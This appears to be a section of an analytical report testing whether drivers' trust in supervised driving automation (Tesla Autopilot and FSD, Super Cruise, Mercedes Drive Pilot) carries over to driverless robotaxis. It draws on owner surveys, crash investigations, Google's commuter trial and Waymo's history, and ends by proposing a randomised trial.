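*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a survey of about 200 owners of each of three systems. Fifty-three per cent of owners with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating it as self-driving, as did 42 per cent with Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. None of these systems can drive without supervision, so the third premise looks true for these owners. Many owners had also had to take over suddenly because the car did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022).

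But most Autopilot owners and nearly all ProPILOT owners did not say they were comfortable. Regular use of partial automation evidently isn't enough to produce this belief, or the three figures would be closer. Both the cars and their owners differ. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, while ProPILOT lets them steer along with it. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35, and men were a majority in both groups but not among ProPILOT owners. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether their confidence grew with use or they already had it when they bought the car.

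Interviews with Tesla drivers give a better idea of how trust follows reliability. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is based on the 103 interviews from which Suryana and colleagues later drew their passages. Most of the drivers had both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta in the same car. Autopilot, the older system, was meant for motorways, and they had used it for more than two years on average. Full Self-Driving Beta was a test version that also worked in cities. Tesla had warned its testers by email that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

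The drivers became more relaxed with Autopilot over time, and a few misused it badly, by hanging weights on the steering wheel or falling asleep. Twenty-two drivers described relying on Autopilot too much, but none described relying too much on the test version. Twenty-five said the test version made driving more work and 19 said it made driving more stressful, whereas 73 said Autopilot reduced their workload.

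These drivers had plenty of experience supervising a Tesla, but it didn't make them trust the new software. They judged each system separately and trusted it roughly in line with how well it worked. This is some evidence that their trust was calibrated, though city streets are harder to drive on whatever the software, and the drivers had used the test version for only eight months. Another driver in the Suryana passages thought the automatic lane changes were unsafe when they first came out, but trusted them after they improved. However, the sample was unusual. Nine in ten of the drivers were men, nearly a third were engineers, and Tesla had given early access to presidents of owners' clubs and to drivers with high safety scores.

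These drivers were careful with software that made frequent mistakes and relaxed with software that made few. A driver can learn from her own experience that a car makes a mistake every ten miles, but not whether it makes a serious one every 50,000 miles or every 5 million. Her trust is therefore likely to be best calibrated when the car makes frequent mistakes.

### Looking at the hazard and waiting

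*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a Volvo study, tested how drivers respond when a nearly perfect automated car fails for the first time. Drivers supervised the car on a test track for half an hour while it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a bag of rubbish that the driver had to avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But despite the reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it.

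These drivers saw the hazard and expected the car to deal with it. Only drivers with high trust in the car crashed, and some hit the object without putting their hands on the wheel. They had seen the car drive well for half an hour, but they had also been warned directly about the system's limits, so their trust clearly exceeded what the evidence warranted. The other 55 drivers avoided the object after the same half hour.

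The result may have been worse on a test track than it would be on a public road, because participants could reasonably assume that the carmaker running the experiment would not let them get hurt, and they had little reason to fear a bag of rubbish.

A trusting disposition probably does not cause such crashes. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53 per cent of an automated system's failures, while low scorers caught 19 per cent. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine. The Volvo drivers' problem was their trust in a particular car, and half an hour of flawless driving had not reduced it.

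### Names and advertising

Drivers have some trust in automation before they ever supervise it. In IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), researchers gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of Level 2 systems, without the brands or any other information, and asked what would be safe to do while using them. Forty-eight per cent of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other four names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

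One of those other names was Super Cruise, the only system of the five designed for hands-free driving. So the names led people both to overestimate and to underestimate what the systems could do. The test measured first impressions of the names, and an owner who has read the manual might judge the system more accurately.

Advertising can have the same effect. IIHS thinks marketing probably contributed to the differences between the three groups of owners, and mentions television commercials for Super Cruise in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song. Mukherjee and colleagues use Dixon's term "autonowashing" for presenting driver assistance as more autonomous than it is.

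In October 2026, Tesla renamed its Full Self-Driving system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading, because the driver has to pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla offered the new name during talks in September and that Germany is supporting approval of the system across the European Union. Tesla changed little else on its German website, where the page for the supervised system still ends with a section on driverless taxis headed "The future is autonomous". Americans can still subscribe to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for $99 a month.

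A survey of owners on both continents would make the change a useful experiment. If Europeans trusted the system less after the same number of miles, the name would be a likely cause, although the European version will also have to follow speed limits more closely, which could affect trust.

If a name or a commercial causes the excess trust, people who have never driven a Tesla can have as much of it as owners. Supervising the automation might even reduce it, as it did for the people in the dissertation experiment who had read the idealised description. But those people saw their cruise control's weaknesses within three drives. An owner whose car makes a serious mistake once in 50,000 miles will probably go years without losing the impression she got from the advertising.

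### What crash investigators found

American investigators have repeatedly found that drivers' excessive trust in automation contributed to crashes of cars they were meant to supervise. In March 2018, Walter Huang died in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot steered his Tesla Model X out of its lane and into a damaged motorway barrier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that Huang did not react because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also blamed the limits of the steering system and Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers.

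Huang had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, so he had seen the failure, corrected it, and kept using Autopilot on that road. If he did trust Autopilot, he trusted it despite having noticed this failure. Perhaps he took the earlier incidents as proof that he could catch the error in time.

In the same month, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* recounts that the employee responsible for monitoring the road was watching television on her phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The NTSB criticised the company for doing too little about its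 operators' complacency.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into Autopilot in 2021, after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to install software with stronger warnings. When NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2024, it concluded that drivers expected more from Autopilot than it could do, and that this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. It then opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued.

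NHTSA's conclusion is almost a direct statement of the third premise. But crash investigators, like those who examined the airline accidents, see only the cases that ended badly. They also have to infer trust from what a driver did, and a bored driver can behave in much the same way as a trusting one.

More recent crashes are harder to interpret because the public knows little about them. Two people died in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, after their Tesla Model 3s stopped in a moving lane of a motorway and were hit by other vehicles. Tesla's reports to the regulator confirm that a driver-assistance system was on in both cars. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how Tesla blacked out the account of what happened and the software version as confidential business information. The Dutch regulator that approved the supervised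 system in April 2026 also kept its safety review secret, at Tesla's request. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on three other deaths and also raised the problem of redacted records.

The cars may have braked for something that wasn't there. Or they may have stopped because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill and did not answer the alerts. In that case supervision failed, and stopping was perhaps even sensible. An owner who wants her trust to match the evidence would need to know which happened.

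### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla responds that its supervised cars crash much less often than others. The German page for the renamed system calls it "7x safer" than human drivers, and Lambert notes that a footnote identifies the benchmark as the estimated American average. If the figure is right, owners who trust the system are better informed than their critics, and crashes like Huang's are tragic exceptions to an excellent record. An owner can also reasonably put more weight on billions of miles than on a few investigations.

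The American average is a poor comparison, though. It includes old cars, teenage drivers and icy country roads, while Tesla's figure covers fairly new cars whose drivers can switch the system off whenever the road looks difficult. New cars also have automatic emergency braking, which works whether or not the car is steering itself. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cicchino in which cars with such brakes had about half as many rear-end crashes. Suppose, with invented figures, that easier roads halve the crash rate, newer cars reduce it by a third and more careful drivers by a quarter. Even with its automation switched off, a Tesla would then look four times safer than average (2 × 1.5 × 1.33), and the automation would account for a factor of only 1.75.

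Critics make bad comparisons too. Mukherjee and colleagues mention an analysis by the car-search company iSeeCars in which Tesla had the highest rate of fatal crashes of any brand, at 5.6 per billion miles. The rate covers all driving in Teslas from model years 2018 to 2022, much of it manual, so it is very weak evidence about Autopilot. A fair test would compare the same drivers in the same cars on the same roads, with the automation on and off, and count crashes the same way each time. The field studies that came closest to this had too few crashes for a firm answer.

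Even a perfect comparison would cover only cars with somebody at the wheel. It could warrant an owner's belief that she is safe when she supervises her Tesla, but it could not show what would happen if she got into the back seat. Tesla's threshold of 10 billion miles for driving without supervision is over 30 times the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but they were counting miles that a car had driven by itself.

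## Whether trust in a supervised system carries over to an unsupervised one

Tesla drivers who relaxed with Autopilot stayed wary of Full Self-Driving Beta, even though they used both in the same car. The on-ramp hypothesis assumes that trust carries over across a bigger difference, from a car the driver can correct at any moment to one that nobody inside controls. This assumption is the fourth premise, and the hypothesis depends on it most.

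### Comfort, purchases, rides and votes

Researchers measure acceptance of driverless cars mainly by asking people how comfortable they would feel in one, whether they would buy one, whether they have ridden in one, and whether the law should allow them.

Survey answers about self-driving cars can differ widely depending on the question. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports on a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. About 25 per cent said they would feel comfortable riding alone in an autonomous car, but only 7 per cent had ridden in one. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) puts the share who had ridden in one at 5 per cent. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, 13 per cent of drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, according to Puma's *Fear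 in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. eDriving reports that 53 per cent said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi, so about a third of drivers fell in between.

People can also refuse to use a technology without wanting to ban it. *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving, Americans want guardrails* (Molla, 2025) describes a poll in which about 70 per cent of Americans would not ride in a robotaxi, while about half thought Tesla's Full Self-Driving should be illegal. The first question concerns a driverless system and the second a supervised one, so the gap is only suggestive. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes another poll, in which 84 per cent opposed removing the driver or safety operator.

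Some surveys combine several attitudes toward automation into one number. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled as Safety Concerns and Trust Gaps Persist* (2026) reports an index based on 2,898 American vehicle owners and seven topics, including riding in driverless cars, sharing the road with them, allowing companies to test them and intending to buy one. The index can stay level while its components move in opposite directions. The press release calls lower-level automation "a critical pathway to broader automated vehicle acceptance", but gives no figures comparing people who have used it with people who haven't.

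Questions about comfort test the fourth premise, while rides, purchases and votes test the fifth, that carried-over trust changes what people do. The two kinds of evidence can disagree. For example, the owner of a Level 2 car may trust robotaxis completely but never take one because she already has a car.

### Owners and everybody else

The largest recent comparison found almost no link between experience of driver assistance and intention to use a Level 3 car. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026) analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries, who had read a description of such a car and said whether they intended to use one. They also reported which of nine assistance features they had used, from blind-spot monitoring to adaptive cruise control. Drivers who had used about two and a half more features (one standard deviation)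 scored only 0.028 standard deviations higher on intention. The corresponding figure was 0.382 for expecting the car to be useful and 0.331 for thinking that friends and family would approve.

This is weaker evidence against carry-over than it looks. The model holds expected usefulness and enjoyment constant, so if years of using adaptive cruise control had convinced a driver that a Level 3 car would be useful, the effect would be attributed to expected usefulness rather than to experience. The questions about usefulness and intention also overlapped heavily, scoring 0.966 on a measure where 1 means the two are indistinguishable, so the 0.382 may partly reflect people giving the same answer twice. A driver could also score several points for experience without ever supervising a car that steers itself.

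Older surveys found much larger gaps. In an early AAA survey, drivers who owned cars with assistance features were 75 per cent more likely to trust the technology, according to Digital Trends' *Education and experience keys to consumer acceptance of self-driving vehicles*. In a later AAA survey of 1,008 Americans, users of driver assistance were 68 per cent more likely to trust semi-autonomous cars (Insurance Journal, 2019), but those cars still need supervision, so the figure doesn't show that trust carries over to unsupervised ones. In a 2017 survey by an American carmakers' association, 62 per cent of drivers with at least two assistance features viewed fully autonomous cars favourably, according to The Drive. Other drivers viewed them much less favourably.

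None of these surveys can show that using the features caused the difference, because people who like new technology are more likely both to buy it and to welcome driverless cars. Imagine a town with 100 enthusiasts, 60 of whom own a Level 2 car, and 100 sceptics, 10 of whom own one. Seventy per cent of the enthusiasts and 20 per cent of the sceptics would ride in a driverless car, whether or not they own a Level 2 car. Across the town, about 63 per cent of owners would ride, compared with 35 per cent of non-owners, because most owners are enthusiasts.

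| | Owners | Willing owners | Non-owners | Willing non-owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 enthusiasts | 60 | 42 | 40 | 28 |
| 100 sceptics | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| Whole town | 70 | 44 (63%) | 130 | 46 (35%) |

A survey of this town would find owners 78 per cent more likely than non-owners to be willing, a slightly bigger gap than AAA's, even though driving had changed nobody's mind. A gap could remain even if owning a Level 2 car made people less willing. If ownership lowered owners' willingness by 10 percentage points, 53 per cent of them would still be willing, a far higher share than among non-owners.

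Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing owners with non-owners who are equally keen on technology, but they have to measure keenness with a questionnaire. Suppose the questionnaire puts one person in five in the wrong group. Among people labelled enthusiasts, 68 per cent of owners and 52 per cent of non-owners would be willing. Among those labelled sceptics, the figures would be 50 and 25 per cent. The original gap of 27 points would shrink to 16 in the first group and 25 in the second, and all of the remaining gap would still be spurious.

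People who got the technology without seeking it out, such as someone whose husband chose the car, would make a better comparison. A separate survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) covered the knowledge and experience of assistance systems among drivers of used and borrowed cars. Surveying such drivers about robotaxis would cost little.

### Before and after a drive

Studies can also avoid the problem by questioning the same people before and after they try the automation. *Does a Test Ride Influence Attitude towards Autonomous Vehicles?* (Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke, 2021), the study closest to the fourth premise, did this with 27 people. They rode on a public road in a Level 2 car, with hands and feet off the controls. Their attitude towards autonomous vehicles improved significantly, especially among people who were anxious about technology.

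This fits the hypothesis, because experience of a supervised car changed attitudes to autonomous ones. But participants took only one ride, there was no comparison group, and they may have wanted to please the people who arranged it. They may also have treated the hands-off ride as a sample of driverless travel. An owner who has spent a year responding to attention warnings is less likely to see a supervised car that way.

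*Acceptance and Trust* (Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues, 2023) reports on 30 people's first drives with Mercedes's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that worked at up to 60 km/h on German motorways when there was a vehicle in front. Participants used it about five times each, for 3.2 minutes on average. Trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a seven-point scale, and intention to use the car rose from 5.60 to 6.03. Their sense of safety hardly changed. This study had no comparison group either, and most participants already liked technology.

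These figures show trust growing within one system, as it did in the adaptive cruise control study, rather than carrying over to another. However, after using Level 3, some participants also let go of the steering wheel in Level 2, until the car warned them to hold it again. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues couldn't tell whether these participants overestimated the Level 2 system or had lost track of which system was on. If the cause was trust, it had carried over in the opposite direction, from an unsupervised system to a supervised one.

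In a much larger road trial, earlier familiarity with automation did not make people more willing to use Level 3 cars. *Does users' experience and evaluation of level 3 automated driving functions predict willingness to use* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2023) reports responses from 294 people who had tried prototypes on motorways and 144 who had tried them in cities. People who found the drive safe, enjoyable and useful were more willing to use the cars. On motorways, the standardised coefficient for familiarity was 0.05 before adjusting for these impressions and −0.02 afterwards.

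The first of those figures avoids the main problem with Saravanos's analysis because it allows familiarity to act through expectations and impressions. But it is imprecise. The calculation seems to include only about 120 of the motorway participants, and the reported p-value implies a range from roughly −0.2 to 0.3, which includes modest carry-over. Most of the trials also had professional safety drivers on board, so in those trials even people in a Level 3 car had somebody watching the road.

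In most of these studies, participants answered questions right after the drive. Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, questioned participants again two weeks later, but about Level 2 cars rather than driverless ones.

### Trust that depends on the brake pedal

A driver can trust a supervised car because she trusts herself to correct it. One Tesla driver interviewed for the study by Suryana and colleagues taps the brakes whenever they feel unsafe or uncertain, and said they had become more comfortable the more they drove. Another thought Autopilot might well brake faster than a person, but concluded, "I always have to rely on myself".

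Suppose a driver believes her car makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000, and that she would catch 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. By her estimate, one trip in 100,000 will go wrong if she supervises the car, compared with one in 1,000 if she doesn't. She can feel completely relaxed while supervising and still have a good reason not to ride unsupervised. More practice may even widen the gap between the two estimates, if it makes her more confident in her ability to correct the car.

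Many people in the general public also want to keep control. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 74 per cent of Americans wanted to be able to take over an autonomous vehicle manually if something went wrong. Waymo forbids its passengers to take over.

Drivers who supervise a car's automation also see failures that people who have never owned the car don't think about, and they can bring those memories to a robotaxi. Of the 37 passages in which drivers in Suryana and colleagues' study felt unsafe, 21 were about braking. One driver didn't fully trust the system because it could "do something wrong very fast", such as braking hard when it detected a pedestrian on a crossing.

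The interviews also contain some evidence for the hypothesis. One driver described getting used to automatic lane changes, then to motorway slip roads, and then having to learn to trust the car in city traffic. Every step was supervised, so the interviews can't show what this driver would do if offered a car without pedals. But the driver might take one more step and let the car go without them. A person who has watched the software improve for years may expect it to keep improving, and that expectation could carry over to an unsupervised car even if trust in today's version does not.

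### Public opinion while Level 2 spread

If trust carried over strongly, fear of driverless cars should have fallen as more people drove Level 2 cars. AAA's surveys and JD Power's index give a rough picture, though they measure different things. The early AAA figure comes from *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars* (Augusta Free Press), the 2022 and 2023 figures from Automotive Fleet, and the earlier index values from a 2023 JD Power press release.

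| Year | Drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car (AAA) | Readiness index out of 100 (JD Power) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | About 75% | |
| 2021 | | 42 |
| 2022 | 55% | 39 |
| 2023 | 68% | 37 |
| 2024 | | 39 |
| 2025 | About 60% | |
| 2026 | | 39 |

Fear was lower in 2025 than in 2017, as the hypothesis predicts, but it rose 13 points between 2022 and 2023, and readiness was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2021. Use of adaptive cruise control did not suddenly fall in 2023, so it does not explain the jump in fear. JD Power blamed low knowledge and news coverage of robotaxi failures, which can evidently outweigh what drivers learn from their own cars.

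The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety surveyed about 2,000 drivers a year for *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026). Trust in Level 2 rose significantly over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with robotaxis and privately owned driverless cars also fell, but comfort with driverless trains rose. If trust in supervised cars readily carried over to unsupervised ones, trust in Levels 4 and 5 should have risen too.

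The foundation also had answers from 316 drivers who took the survey in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. It asked which level they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. Converting its percentages back into people gives the following changes:

| Preferred level | First survey | Later survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 | 76 | 100 |
| Level 4 or 5 | 107 | 80 |

Twenty-one people moved from Level 4 or 5 to Level 2, and only eight moved the other way. Some movement towards the middle is normal when people answer the same question twice, because those who chose the top level can't go any higher, but that doesn't explain why so many more people moved down than up. Many people seem to have settled on Level 2. However, these 316 people were not a representative sample, and the full national samples showed no significant trend in preferences for Levels 4 and 5. People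 who would rather own a Level 2 car may also be happy to ride in a robotaxi.

National trends are also too imprecise to detect a modest effect, though they make strong carry-over unlikely. The published analysis doesn't separate drivers who had used Level 2 from those who hadn't. If a fifth of drivers used it, and this raised the share of them willing to ride in a driverless car by 10 percentage points, the national figure would rise by two points. That is about the margin of error in a survey of 2,000 people, and a single widely reported crash could offset it.

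### Riding with nobody at the wheel

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more comfortable with them than people who haven't. In a Pew Research Center survey, 40 per cent of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. In the TBD National Center's survey, which Batur and Pendyala describe, riders were roughly three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone, and having ridden predicted comfort better than anything else measured.

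In JD Power's 2024 survey, 76 per cent of robotaxi riders were confident, against 20 per cent of the general population. *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* concludes from this that consumers become more confident "after just one ride". But the survey compared different people, and the selection problem is worse here than with car owners. Getting into a driverless taxi already takes some acceptance, so the riders include few of the people who were most afraid.

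Pew's figures show roughly how much selection would explain the whole gap. If 5 per cent of adults have ridden and 40 per cent of those are comfortable, comfortable riders make up 2 per cent of adults and comfortable non-riders another 4.75 per cent. If riding had no effect on comfort, about 30 per cent of comfortable people would have taken a ride, compared with about 3 per cent of the rest. That ninefold difference is large but conceivable. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education, and having a degree presumably affects the decision to board a robotaxi less than being unafraid of it does.

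According to its press release, JD Power also found that 34 per cent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident. Those people could have ridden but hadn't, so we might expect them to be less confident than the rest of the country. Perhaps seeing the cars every day reassured them, or perhaps companies chose cities where people already liked the idea.

Many robotaxi riders probably had not used Level 2 first. The market-research company GWI found that 34 per cent of ride-hailing users and 33 per cent of public transport users were attracted to autonomous vehicles, and suggested that they are used to not being in control. They therefore have less to give up than drivers do. Electric-car owners were more interested still, at 44 per cent, but they also tend to be early adopters, which may explain their interest. Level 2 may still influence the people who use it, but robotaxis could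 attract enough passengers without it.

A ride in a driverless car plausibly changes attitudes more than months in a Level 2 car, since it gives people direct experience of what they fear. The surveys fit this. The gaps between riders and non-riders are very large, while the coefficient for assistance features in Saravanos's analysis is tiny. But each comparison mixes the effect of experience with existing differences between the people who have it and those who don't, so the ratio of the two would be meaningless.

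### Lending cars at random

Random assignment would remove the selection problem. Researchers could recruit several hundred drivers in a city with robotaxis who had never used Level 2 automation or ridden in a driverless car. They would lend everyone the same car model for six months and choose at random whose car could steer itself. Enjoying a new car would then affect both groups equally.

At the end, the researchers would offer everyone several trips, each with a choice between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver, and record which they took. Varying the prices would help separate people who want a driverless ride from people who want a free one. The researchers would also ask how comfortable people felt with driverless cars, whether they would buy one, and what the law should allow, and they would repeat the offer a few months later. They would have to count everyone in the group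 they were randomly assigned to, including people who never switched the automation on, because dropping those people would bring back the self-selection of enthusiasts that random assignment was meant to prevent.

If the on-ramp hypothesis is right, the Level 2 group will take more driverless trips than the others. If its members trusted their Level 2 cars more but took no more driverless trips, their trust didn't carry over to driverless cars. If they took fewer, supervising had made them less willing to ride in one. More trips alone wouldn't show that they trusted driverless cars too much, so the researchers should also ask both groups how often they think such cars make serious mistakes, and compare the answers with the cars' record. A third group could take several robotaxi rides instead of borrowing a car. This would allow a fair comparison between supervising a car and riding in a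 driverless one, which the surveys can't provide.

The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who take a driverless trip. If 35 per cent of the drivers without automation did so, detecting a rise to 45 per cent would take about 370 people in each group. Detecting a rise to 40 per cent would take nearly 1,500.

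Nobody seems to have run this trial, though researchers have carried out most of its parts separately. The American study lent 120 people Level 2 cars for four weeks, but all of them got the automation, and no driverless ride followed. *How experience of use influences mass-market drivers' willingness to consider a battery electric vehicle* (Skippon, Kinnear and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of whether driving an electric car changes people's willingness to consider having one, which is nearly the same question about a different technology. Just Auto describes a British project that gave 247 consumers an electric or hybrid car for two months, so long loans on that scale are practical. However, a trial that split 247 people into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 17 percentage points or more.

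A carmaker such as Tesla could run a cheaper version by holding a lottery for six free months of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) among owners who had never subscribed, in cities where robotaxis operate. A robotaxi company would then send the winners and losers the same offer of a ride. The result would apply to Tesla owners rather than to the public, but the hypothesis is partly about them.

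## How Tesla and Waymo moved to cars without a supervising driver

No experiment has tested the fifth premise, that trust carried over from supervised automation changes what people use, buy or permit. But Tesla and Waymo have taken opposite routes to driverless cars. Tesla has sold supervised automation to its customers for about a decade and is now trying to remove the supervisor. Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project. Google planned to sell a supervised system but dropped the plan after testing the system on its own staff. If supervising a car prepares people to accept driverless ones, Tesla should have found it easier than Waymo to win acceptance for its driverless cars.

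### Google's commuters

In the autumn of 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), a blog post from when Google still ran the project, describes the trial. Volunteers drove to the motorway, merged, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention all the time. They signed a promise to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

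All the volunteers said the commute had become less tiring. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. But the volunteers did not watch the road as they had promised. While travelling at 65 miles an hour, one man turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Google concluded that people trust technology "very quickly once they see it works".

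In 2017, Waymo released footage from 2013 of employees napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour. "What we found was pretty scary," said Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik (The Truth About Cars, *Is Human Involvement a Liability When It Comes to Autonomous Driving?*, 2017). He said it was hard for these drivers to take over because they had lost track of their surroundings. According to CleanTechnica (2017), Google had originally planned to release a highway-only system to get a product to market quickly.

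Google's account is weaker evidence about drivers than the field studies. It gives anecdotes rather than counts, so it doesn't establish how many volunteers misbehaved or whether they got worse from week to week. It also doesn't compare their behavior with how they acted in ordinary cars, where plenty of commuters look at their phones. By 2017 Waymo also had a commercial reason to show the clips, and WardsAuto remarked at the time that the story undermined potential competitors.

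Still, the volunteers behaved much as the first three premises predict. They stopped watching and trusted the car more than an early prototype deserved. The hypothesis then predicts that such people will start asking for cars that need no supervision. But according to Google, it was the people studying the footage who decided to build a driverless car.

### The failure-of-supervision argument

Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged. It cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a government study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts and take over. In 17 seconds, a car at motorway speed covers more than a quarter of a mile. Krafcik thought better software would worsen the problem, telling WardsAuto, "The better you make it, the more people will check out".

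This reasoning, which doesn't depend on public trust, is the failure-of-supervision argument. A partly automated car is safe only if someone catches its mistakes, but people are bad at catching them, and improving the car makes people worse at it. The company should therefore remove the supervisor instead of trying to help her.

The cockpit experiments only partly support the argument, because people supervised the less reliable computer no better than the more reliable one. Krafcik's claim about improvement may therefore not hold everywhere.

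Bad supervision is a good reason not to sell a car that needs supervising, but it doesn't make the car ready to drive alone, because even a bad supervisor catches some errors. If a distracted driver corrects 80 per cent of her car's dangerous errors, the software has to become five times more reliable just to make up for losing her. The improvement needed is somewhat smaller if she sometimes causes crashes herself by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment.

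Google seems to have understood this, since it kept test drivers in its cars for years after the trial. In November 2017, Waymo (2017) announced that some of its cars were driving on public roads in part of the Phoenix area with nobody in the driver's seat. By then its fleet had driven more than 3.5 million autonomous miles. Waymo also relied on supervised automation, but it paid people to supervise the cars instead of selling the cars to them. Paid supervisors can still fail to watch the road, as happened in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe a few months later.

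Google also made this choice because it wanted to help people who can't drive. A supervised car is no use to someone who is blind. A company without that aim might have responded to the trial by installing better driver monitoring instead.

Waymo's application to run driverless cars describes everyone aboard, including Waymo's own employees, as "passengers only". Remote staff still assist the cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in California between July and September in which they did so, or about one every 200 miles. These staff are not supervisors in the sense used here if the car itself signals for help, because then nobody has to watch for problems.

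### Level 3, the middle step

A Level 3 car still needs a driver but lets her stop watching the road. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, set the first international rules for such systems on motorways. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. After a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, which would have been too short for some participants in the government study that Google cited.

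Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later raised the system's top speed to 95 km/h. After weak demand and high costs, it left the system out of its revised S-Class in January 2026 and focused on a Level 2 system that also works in cities.

Many Mercedes owners already had Level 2, so if supervising a car makes drivers want to supervise less, they should have been good customers for Drive Pilot, but few bought it. However, it was an expensive option that worked only on motorways and, for its first few years, only in slow traffic, so a driver could trust it completely and still see no reason to pay for it. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues found that people who tried it on German motorways came to trust it more, so distrust is probably not the main reason it sold badly.

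Carmakers also have an incentive to stay at Level 2. When a Level 3 system is driving, the manufacturer can expect much of the blame for a crash. At Level 2 the driver is responsible throughout, so the manufacturer can offer a system that attempts far more, on city streets and at full speed, and rely on the driver to correct its mistakes. This incentive keeps supervising drivers in cars regardless of what the public thinks of driverless ones.

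### Tesla's owners as supervisors

Tesla planned to have owners supervise their cars until a software update made supervision unnecessary, and it has promoted this idea since 2016. Fortune (2025) describes how Tesla put the necessary computer into every car it built, whether or not the buyer had paid for the software, so that older cars would be ready for the update.

Tesla uses its customers' driving to train the software and to produce the crash statistics it advertises. In January 2026, Musk said that the company needed 10 billion miles of data, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026). Customers passed that total later in the year, but they still have to watch the road.

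Waymo first took drivers out of its cars after about 3.5 million miles, roughly a 3,000th of Tesla's threshold. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Waymo started in one small area and also drove billions of miles in simulation, while Tesla wants software that works almost anywhere. But these differences are a reason to doubt that any mileage total is enough by itself. More miles can improve the software by exposing it to rare events, but miles with a driver ready to brake are weak evidence of how the car would perform alone.

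Supervised driving has helped Tesla win permission for more supervised driving. By the end of September 2026, nine EU countries allowed Tesla's supervised system, and more than 100,000 European users had driven over 160 million kilometres with it, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's results. All of those approvals require the driver to keep watching. Tesla is asking regulators elsewhere to allow it too.

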